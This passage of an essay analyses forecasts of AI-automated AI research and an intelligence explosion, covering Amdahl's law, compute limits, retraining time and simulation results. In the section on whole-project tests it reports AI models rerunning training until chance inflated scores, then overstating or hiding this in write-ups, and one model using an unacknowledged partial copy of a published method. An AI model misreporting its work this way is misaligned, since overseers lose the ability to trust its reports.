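As before, A is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents a and b measure how much experiments and labour contribute to progress. κ (kappa) measures how much better software increases the experimentation possible on the same chips, and δ (delta) measures how much it improves the automated researchers. If K and L, the physical computing used for experiments and labour, stay fixed, progress accelerates when aκ + bδ is greater than β.

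δ is the least certain value because no earlier technology did its own research. κ determines whether the shortage of experiments lasts. If κ is 1, doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If δ is also 1, the number of researchers doubles too. The ceiling then rises as the software improves, even if thinking can't replace experiments at all.

The historical evidence is less favourable to acceleration if experiments also came to need less computing power in the past. In that case, labs' research effort grew faster than their staff and chips did, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r falls from 0.96 to about 0.6. Acceleration requires r to be above 1.

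If experiments have to be near the size of the leading models, κ may be close to zero. Labs normally use better software to train better models with the same computing power or more, so an experiment at that scale takes as many chips as before. Davidson replies that over the past decade training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments each year, but algorithmic progress didn't slow.

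However, the worldwide total may be the wrong measure, because the labs that make most of the progress may have kept their supply of large experiments roughly steady. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the computing used for leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 16- to 25-fold in two years.

A lab could also stop making its models more capable for a while and instead train equally capable ones with less and less computing power. Each experiment would then need less computing power, and the same chips would run more automated researchers. Those researchers would be no smarter than before, and the lab would eventually have to go back to training more capable models to reach superintelligence.

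## Partly automated research and the need for human judgement

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, 100 million AI copies can do a researcher's whole job. If AI can do only part of the job, people have to do the rest, and research can go only as fast as they work.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a research project takes a team ten weeks, and AI learns to do seven weeks' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes three weeks, so research runs at most 3.3 times faster. If AI does nine weeks' worth, the project takes one week and research runs ten times faster. In general, if AI does a share p of the work instantly, research runs at most 1/(1 − p) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

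Automating the first 90% of the work can make research up to ten times faster, and automating the next 9% raises that limit to a hundred times. Adding more copies of an AI researcher doesn't change these limits, so even 100 million copies can't make research more than ten times faster while people still do a tenth of the work.

The ceilings also assume that people accept the AI's work without looking at it. The table adds the time people spend checking.

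| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up if checking takes a tenth as long as the work | Speed-up if checking takes a quarter as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 4 |

If checking an AI system's work takes people a quarter as long as doing it themselves, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% doesn't help much, because people already spend most of their time checking. A more capable AI system that needs just as much supervision may add little.

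Amdahl's law assumes that every task is essential and that doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another (an elasticity of substitution of zero). Labs, however, can drop some human tasks, or run ten versions of an experiment instead of asking a senior researcher to choose one. Running ten versions takes ten times the compute, so a lab short of compute would find it hard to do without good judgement about what to test.

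### The reply that only one job matters

Aschenbrenner takes this objection seriously and uses the 70% example in Situational Awareness. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why automating most of the work people did in 1800 didn't cause explosive growth. People moved to the work that remained, which then limited growth. Aschenbrenner accepts the economics but replies that an intelligence explosion requires automating only one job, AI research, even if people still do other jobs such as cutting hair.

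This is a good answer to people who point out how hard it will be to automate nursing or plumbing. It doesn't remove the bottleneck within the researcher's job, and he concedes that the last 10% of that job might be particularly hard to automate. He expects AI to be better than the best engineers at coding while it still has blind spots elsewhere. By the time it reaches human level at its weakest skill, it would be far above human level at the others, so automating the last part of the job could bring a large jump.

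He thinks the last stretch would delay things by a couple of years, and gives a slower timeline to allow for it:

- In 2026–27, an automated engineer with blind spots speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027–28, automated researchers do more than 90% of the job, and progress runs at least three times faster.
- In 2028–29, full automation brings a speed-up of ten times or more, and then superintelligence.

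His threefold speed-up at 90% automation is well below the tenfold ceiling, so he seems to assume that other things also slow research. The threefold figure is close to what the formula in the previous section gives for ten times the labour on the same chips, if labour and computing have equal weights and an elasticity of 1.

The "couple of years" estimate is harder to defend. He expects researchers to close the gap by removing some obvious limitation or by building one more generation of models. He is extrapolating from the pace of recent progress, and he doesn't identify which skills would still be missing or why one more generation would supply them.

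### The work that goes into AI research

Estimating how much of the job remains requires a list of its tasks. American economists use O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. The occupation closest to AI researcher includes analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything a lab does.

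Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the course of a project: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and maintaining a stable service for customers. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5. At 2, AI helps but a person does most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

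Epoch AI split tasks wherever AI might automate one part much earlier than another, and took extra care with tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to try a training recipe at larger scale. If "running experiments" were a single task, it could look almost automated even though one human decision within it was holding up everything else.

The ratings are subjective, and the list describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings, and they might create new kinds of work. Amdahl's law also uses the share of time that tasks take, not the share of tasks.

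Researchers have expected the early categories to be the hardest to automate. Those interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, thought AI would take over engineering sooner than generating ideas, because it lacked the reasoning, originality and reliability that generating ideas requires. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), ranks the work by difficulty, from engineering through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership. The report draws on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025.

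They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. A realistic test would need a lab's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep secret. Public versions may already be in the models' training data.

### Two tests of whole research projects

Most tests of AI research, including the speedrun and autoresearch described earlier, give an agent a number to improve and let a program score the result. These tests leave out much of what a researcher has to judge, such as what evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. Two studies in 2026 tested agents on entire research projects.

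*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a new method that beat a strong existing one.

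On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding gains from outside the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. A lab using these agents would have to check every result, which would put its speed-up nearer the right-hand columns of the table above.

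Turning a known idea into a working method also takes judgement, for example about whether a bad result comes from a flawed idea or a bug in the code. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the SDPO paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also fell short, though they had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

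The test sets a high bar, because SDPO is a success chosen from the published literature. Most human researchers with one attempt and the same chips probably wouldn't match it either. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's own staff can get from the model, because the company deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

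In the other study, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the authors could judge the work in detail because they had spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

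One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. For each question, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for tokens, and separate credit for renting GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

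The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' early ones, but discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It still had 110 hours left, but instead of going back to look for a better approach, it wrote a paper arguing that none would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unused.

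The agents also received good criticism but didn't use it well. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their own setup had caused Opus 4.8's mistakes. The new agent made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It did better than Opus 4.8 in one respect, finding real data in which the shift had occurred naturally.

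Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents didn't inflate their results. They began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch AI's models had a score to beat.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These biases could decide a borderline case, but neither paper was close to acceptance. A more important uncertainty is how much a lab's progress depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on steadily improving a known score. If most progress comes from improving known scores, the agents' poor judgement matters less than the rejections suggest.

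Models also fall short on more routine research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. As noted earlier, newer models also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

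The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects human judgement to remain a bottleneck. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that an intelligence explosion needs a loop in which models keep improving models, each generation brings a larger gain than the last, and friction doesn't build up. He agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development, but he expects friction to make progress look closer to linear than exponential.

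Part of the friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one score, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful to its users. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

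He also doubts that people can direct enough agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. The experiment in which 1,024 agents claimed their own tasks suggests that people can leave dividing up the work to AI. But those agents were recreating existing programs, so they didn't have to decide what was worth building.

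The last source of friction is authority. Research computing costs billions of dollars, and Lambert expects company leaders to keep deciding who gets it. He thinks this will slow research only slightly, but permanently. Leaders could keep making these decisions even if AI would make better ones, though competition could push them to give up that control. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who said that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

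Lambert makes a strong case that better coding agents alone won't cause an explosion. His case is weaker against a true automated researcher, which by definition could balance many measures and choose its own projects. He gives reasons why such a system is hard to build, but none for why progress would stay slow once a lab had one.

### Where researchers disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including eleven current or former staff of leading AI companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

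The interviewees disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder.

The interviewees agreed less about why. Two thought that AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience find this difficult, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the most valuable ideas are exceptional. A company researcher thought the main threshold was whether a model could judge its own answers, and that once it could, human time would stop being a constraint.

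The AI reviewers recognised many of the problems in the rejected papers, but the agents still didn't fix them, which suggests that judgement alone may not be enough. However, both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Each group also had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched models improve for years and seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Sceptics said the companies have to impress investors. Some interviewees noted that the strongest believers tend to leave universities for the labs. The sample can't show how common these views are, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were recruited through personal connections.

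CSET's workshop brought similar disagreements into one room. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

- In an explosion, AI takes over a growing share of the work, the productivity boost rises from 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and the remaining bottlenecks soon give way.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the extra effort buys too little progress to keep the loop going.
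- Under Amdahl's law, AI automates some tasks and never manages others, which then set the pace.
- With an "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

If new tasks for people appear as AI automates existing ones, the human share of the work doesn't simply shrink. Suppose AI does 90% of the original work instantly, making research ten times faster. If the new tasks take people as long as the remaining 10%, the speed-up falls to five times.

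Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. If models are bad at using a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a lack of general intelligence, while optimists see poor software that engineers will soon fix. If AI automates more tasks, optimists expect the trend to continue, while sceptics reply that those tasks were the easiest to define and score. The 2026 tests fit both views, because agents' mastery of the engineering could mean that they will master judgement next or that they have only done the easy part.

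Researchers could learn more by tracking how long AI takes to get through each stage of research automation, or whether staff at the labs keep having to take on new kinds of work. But there may be little data about the last stages until shortly before full automation.

### Signs that AI's judgement is improving

Opus 4.8, the model that failed both of Kirgis and colleagues' projects, has beaten experienced people at a different kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about half an hour on a single chip. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each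 to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results, so human judgement about where to begin seems to have added nothing on these problems. But the problems had public benchmarks and experiments that took few resources to run, so an agent could try something, see the score and try again. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, by contrast, the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

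The line between these two kinds of problem can move. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could score open-ended research, and a lab could then train models on those scores. The obstacle is the reviewer's accuracy, because a model trained on an inaccurate reviewer's scores would learn to write papers that look good, whether or not the research is sound.

Newer models are also better at the judgements involved in scored tasks. Prime Intellect gave its speedrun agents no internet access, because agents in earlier experiments may have relied too much on existing proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, which were worse at choosing experiments, carrying them out carefully and interpreting noisy results. The winning methods still resembled published ones, but much of a lab's progress may come from combining known methods well.

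More thinking also helped with open-ended questions. In trial runs for Kirgis and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. With reasoning, its literature reviews impressed the reviewers, but it still made the same basic mistakes.

Anthropic reports that people now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. If people did 9% of the work, Amdahl's law would allow at most an elevenfold speed-up. But a share of decisions isn't a share of time, and some decisions matter much more than others. Choosing to pursue a new training method can commit a lab's chips for months, and may matter more than thousands of decisions about individual experiments. Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental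 work between major shifts in method, which leaves open who would find the next shift.

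## Training time and the limits of software efficiency

Automated researchers with good judgement and enough chips for experiments would still have to train the models they design, and training a leading model now takes about three months. Software also can't become more efficient forever, so they would eventually have few improvements left to find.

### Bigger jumps and shorter runs

A better training algorithm doesn't make the automated researchers smarter until the lab trains a new model with it. If each training run takes three months, the lab could complete only four runs, one after another, in the year of the forecast, and each model would lack whatever the researchers discovered while it was training.

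Aschenbrenner gives two replies in Situational Awareness. The lab could do only a handful of training runs in the year and make a bigger jump with each. Or it could use one of the five orders of magnitude to speed up training. Training an equally good model with a tenth of the computing takes a tenth of the time on the same chips, so a 90-day run would take nine days. The other four orders of magnitude would go into making models more capable.

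Both replies have a drawback, because a long run ends with outdated methods and a short run uses less compute. If software improves at a steady rate, the best model on any given date comes from a run that lasts as long as software takes to become 2.7 times as efficient. At five OOMs a year, that is about a month. A 90-day or nine-day run that finished on the same date would give the model roughly half as much effective compute.

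Progress would therefore come in steps. During a run, the lab's newest model would stay the same while improvements accumulated for the next one. If the lab found five OOMs in a year and did two runs, each new model would be about 2.5 OOMs ahead of the last, roughly half the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner calls this "kind of scary". Nobody would have an intermediate model to test before a much more capable one arrived.

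Labs have been lengthening their training runs, which Epoch AI estimates supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That trend may end around 2027. Cutting a run to days would also mean spreading a smaller job across all the chips, and keeping them busy gets harder as each chip's share of the work shrinks.

### How much retraining slows an explosion

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) assumes that progress would accelerate if new models needed no training. In that case, his rough median estimate is that software efficiency must double five times before progress runs twice as fast. With retraining, the lab must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing. Acceleration therefore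 takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most, because if one doubling would have been enough without it, two are needed.

This calculation assumes that labs shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives while runs are still long. The table gives the time from full automation until the equations produce infinite efficiency. Nearly all the growth comes at the end, so five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would take almost as long to reach.

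| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining doesn't stop the acceleration in any of these cases, but it can keep a decade of progress from fitting into a year. If the first run takes 100 days, the decade fits only in the most aggressive row, while a 30-day run makes it fit in the middle row too. Aschenbrenner expects partly automated research to speed up progress for a year or two before full automation, which would give labs a reason and the means to shorten their training runs in advance.

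Retraining made little difference in the simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The simulations assume that training gets faster in step with software progress, as in the 20% calculation. If training can't be split across enough chips to speed it up that much, retraining would cause a longer delay.

### Gains without a new training run

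Davidson's calculations leave out improvements that don't require training a model from scratch. A lab can give a model better prompts and tools, store its numbers with less precision so that it runs faster, or send easy tasks to a smaller model. It can also fine-tune the model or continue its training with reinforcement learning.

Methods that improve a model after pretraining can add a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion could begin with automated researchers finding a reinforcement learning method worth a couple of orders of magnitude of improvement, which would give them a head start before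 the first big training run. Davidson and Houlden warn that improving the same underlying model may bring strongly diminishing returns.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, reduces the compute needed to train some new models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed about 3% of its training compute. A lab could use distillation to run more automated researchers on the same chips, but they would be no smarter than the model they learned from.

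### The upper bound, and reasons to expect five OOMs

Aschenbrenner accepts that algorithmic efficiency has a limit. He says a gain of 25 orders of magnitude must exceed it, because a lab could then train a GPT-4-level model in fewer than about ten arithmetic operations.

This bound is very loose. If a GPT-4-level model needs even a billion parameters, setting each one once takes a billion operations, which lowers the bound to about 16 OOMs. These limits apply only to training the same model with less computing. A lab could also use better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same computing, and Aschenbrenner thinks this might produce results that would take 25 more OOMs of hardware with today's designs.

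He has several reasons for thinking that at least five OOMs remain:

- Researchers found about five in the last decade, and another decade's worth should be possible.
- Today's methods are crude. Llama 3, a model from Meta, spends as much computing on predicting the word "and" as on the answer to a hard question. Models also reason by writing out their thoughts, which is probably less efficient than reasoning internally.
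- People differ widely in intelligence although their brains are built almost alike, so small changes to a design may matter a great deal.
- People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI models need.

The examples of waste are persuasive because each is something a better design could fix. The trend of the last decade is weaker evidence, since changes like the switch to the Transformer happen only once.

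People learn from far less data than language models do, but the estimated gap in computation is much smaller. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. By Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, training GPT-4 took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, or 10 to 100 times as many.

### Estimating the distance that remains

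Davidson and Houlden estimate that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) before reaching its limits, starting from the first system that can fully automate AI research. They assume that a lab trains this system with 10^28 operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest lab could use by the end of the decade. That is four OOMs more than human learning takes. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range of two to six OOMs for this gap.

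They then ask how much more efficient learning could be than it is in people.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
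| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Sharing internal states instead of using language | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they reduced the upper figure to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

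The largest gain comes from more data, and it rests on a bold extrapolation. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a network should train on about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. A brain has about 10^14 connections, and Davidson and Houlden assume that it takes in one piece of data a second, or about a billion in 30 years. If the laws applied to brains, a better-balanced network could match the brain with 4.5 OOMs less computation. That network would have only about 400 million connections and learn from about eight billion pieces of data. It is hard to believe that a network 250,000 times smaller than the brain could match it just by learning for longer.

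Davidson and Houlden also use the total as the room for raising ability with the same computing, although much of the list concerns reaching human ability with less computing. AI systems that can't fully automate research may find many of the easy improvements first, leaving fewer for the explosion. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". The largest past gain they cite is 2 OOMs in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

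Five OOMs would fit within even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, but a limit can slow progress long before a lab reaches it. They assume that r, the returns to research effort, falls steadily to zero at the limit. From their median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or about two of their median 11 OOMs. Progress then stops accelerating but continues. They concede that returns could fall much sooner or stay high until the last OOM.

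### Whether gains depend on growing computing

Recent measurements don't show software progress slowing overall. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that models become about three times more efficient to run each year, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, though matching a model is easier than building a better one.

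The source of the gains seems to be changing. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) put overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5-fold a year, but gave a rough guess of somewhat below threefold for progress in predicting text, as labs turned to reinforcement learning and better data.

It is less clear whether the gains would continue without more computing, because some innovations, such as multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs, help mainly in large models. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 91% of the total efficiency gain to such innovations when the results are extended to the largest training runs of 2025.

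In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson agrees that such algorithms make an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with three times as many in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. With only the 2025 amount of computing, the new methods might be 2.5 times as efficient.

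He guesses that labs measure progress this way, from one model to the next, so only a year's growth in computing inflates the figure, far less than in a comparison across a decade. Even this small correction lowers r by about a quarter, enough to turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. In September 2026 Davidson had considered a larger correction in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). If progress ran half as fast with constant training compute, r would halve, which could "very plausibly block" an explosion. No lab has published the comparison needed to determine the size of the correction.

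Some evidence suggests that gains can continue without more computing. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. The NanoGPT speedrun tests this more directly, because all contestants use the same hardware. METR estimated in July 2026 that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, most of the gains in the contest's medium-sized version came from scaling up innovations made in the small one. However, both models are tiny compared with those of leading labs.

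If better data explains much of the progress, limits on improving data matter too. So far labs have raised data quality by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better data than people have ever produced. Davidson expects this to slow progress, perhaps making every step take 50% longer, without ending the acceleration. He says data in many areas is already close to the level of the best experts, and progress there may not have slowed.

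Estimates of how fast software efficiency is improving vary too much to show whether it is fast enough for an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four of them into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, which gives returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). A twofold rate would give returns of 0.8, and a tenfold rate 2.7. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so even a high rate wouldn't establish that an explosion would occur.

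## Models of how fast and how far AI would improve

Several forecasters have combined these quantities into models of what happens after AI takes over AI research. They rely on much of the same evidence but disagree about whether a decade of software progress could happen in a year.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation on the day a lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The lab never gets more chips or pauses for safety or legal checks. As software improves, the same chips do more research.

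Four inputs determine the path, and Davidson and Houlden give each one a range:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves on the first day than it did with human researchers. The range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, with a median of 11.
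- The penalty for parallel labour, p, is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. The range is 0.15 to 0.6. At the median of 0.3, twice as many researchers work only 23% faster.

Davidson and Houlden based the initial speed-up partly on a survey that asked five AI researchers to imagine this situation. The researchers' answers averaged a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress, which would mean tenfold for software alone. When the survey asked about each source of the gain separately, the answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple formula gave 15-fold. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easiest improvements.

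The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before automation. That is faster than most measurements of training efficiency, because they count any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies, including one that makes each copy smarter. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days. After that:

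next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

This is the rule from the toy example of researchers writing papers, with p added. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the limit.

Tracing a run with the central values requires measuring the distance to the limit in software doublings. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra computing. A year of overall progress therefore equals eight software doublings, so a limit 11 years away is 88 doublings away.

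| Months since full automation | Software doublings so far | r | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 3.3 | 10 | 1.06 | 9 days |
| 4.7 | 15 | 1.00 | 9 days |
| 7.7 | 25 | 0.86 | 10 days |
| 11.7 | 35 | 0.72 | 17 days |
| 29 | 49 | 0.53 | 94 days |

Most of the gain in this run comes from the speed-up on the first day, and later acceleration adds little. Progress peaks at almost 11 times its pace before automation after about five months, when r drops below 1. After 29 months, software is improving slightly more slowly than it did before automation.

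Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden found a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. They round these to 60% and 20%. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

### Two meanings of "a decade in a year"

Aschenbrenner's decade of progress includes only software. Davidson and Houlden measure progress in years of software and computing advances combined, but in their simulation software must supply all of it. Their three years therefore equal six years of software progress, and their ten years equal twenty.

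| Forecast | Years of software progress | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's decade in a year | 10 | 5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, about 60% likely | 6 or more | 3 or more |
| Davidson and Houlden, about 20% likely | 20 or more | 10 or more |
| First year of the run traced above | 9 | 4.4 |

The run with central values comes close to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 40% chance of five years of overall progress in one year, if the probability falls smoothly between their two published figures. They assume effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so five years of progress equals five orders of magnitude (OOMs). The 40% is at the top of the range Davidson gives separately for the chance of five OOMs, which allows for a shortage of computing power.

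Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, shows which ones matter most.

| Input | Range | Years of software progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 2 to 13 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 2 to 22 |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 16 years | 7 to 10 |
| Penalty for parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | about 9 throughout |

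The distance to the limits makes little difference here because r falls below 1 long before the software nears them. The distance matters much more when r is high. With an r of 3.6, software reaches the limits in about eight months.

Davidson and Houlden give no range for a fifth assumption, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. They set it at 1, which puts no ceiling on the speed-up. The earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.71, had a ceiling of 5.7-fold, which is below their central starting value of 8.

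They also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They think it rose because software would be less advanced at the start of this version, so they gave it a higher r and a more distant limit.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

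*AI 2027* forecast how long AI would take to reach particular abilities, rather than how many times software would double. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defined four milestones and estimated how long a company's human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help or more chips. They then divided each time by the speed-up they expected from AI. They assumed that the company would reach the first milestone in March 2027.

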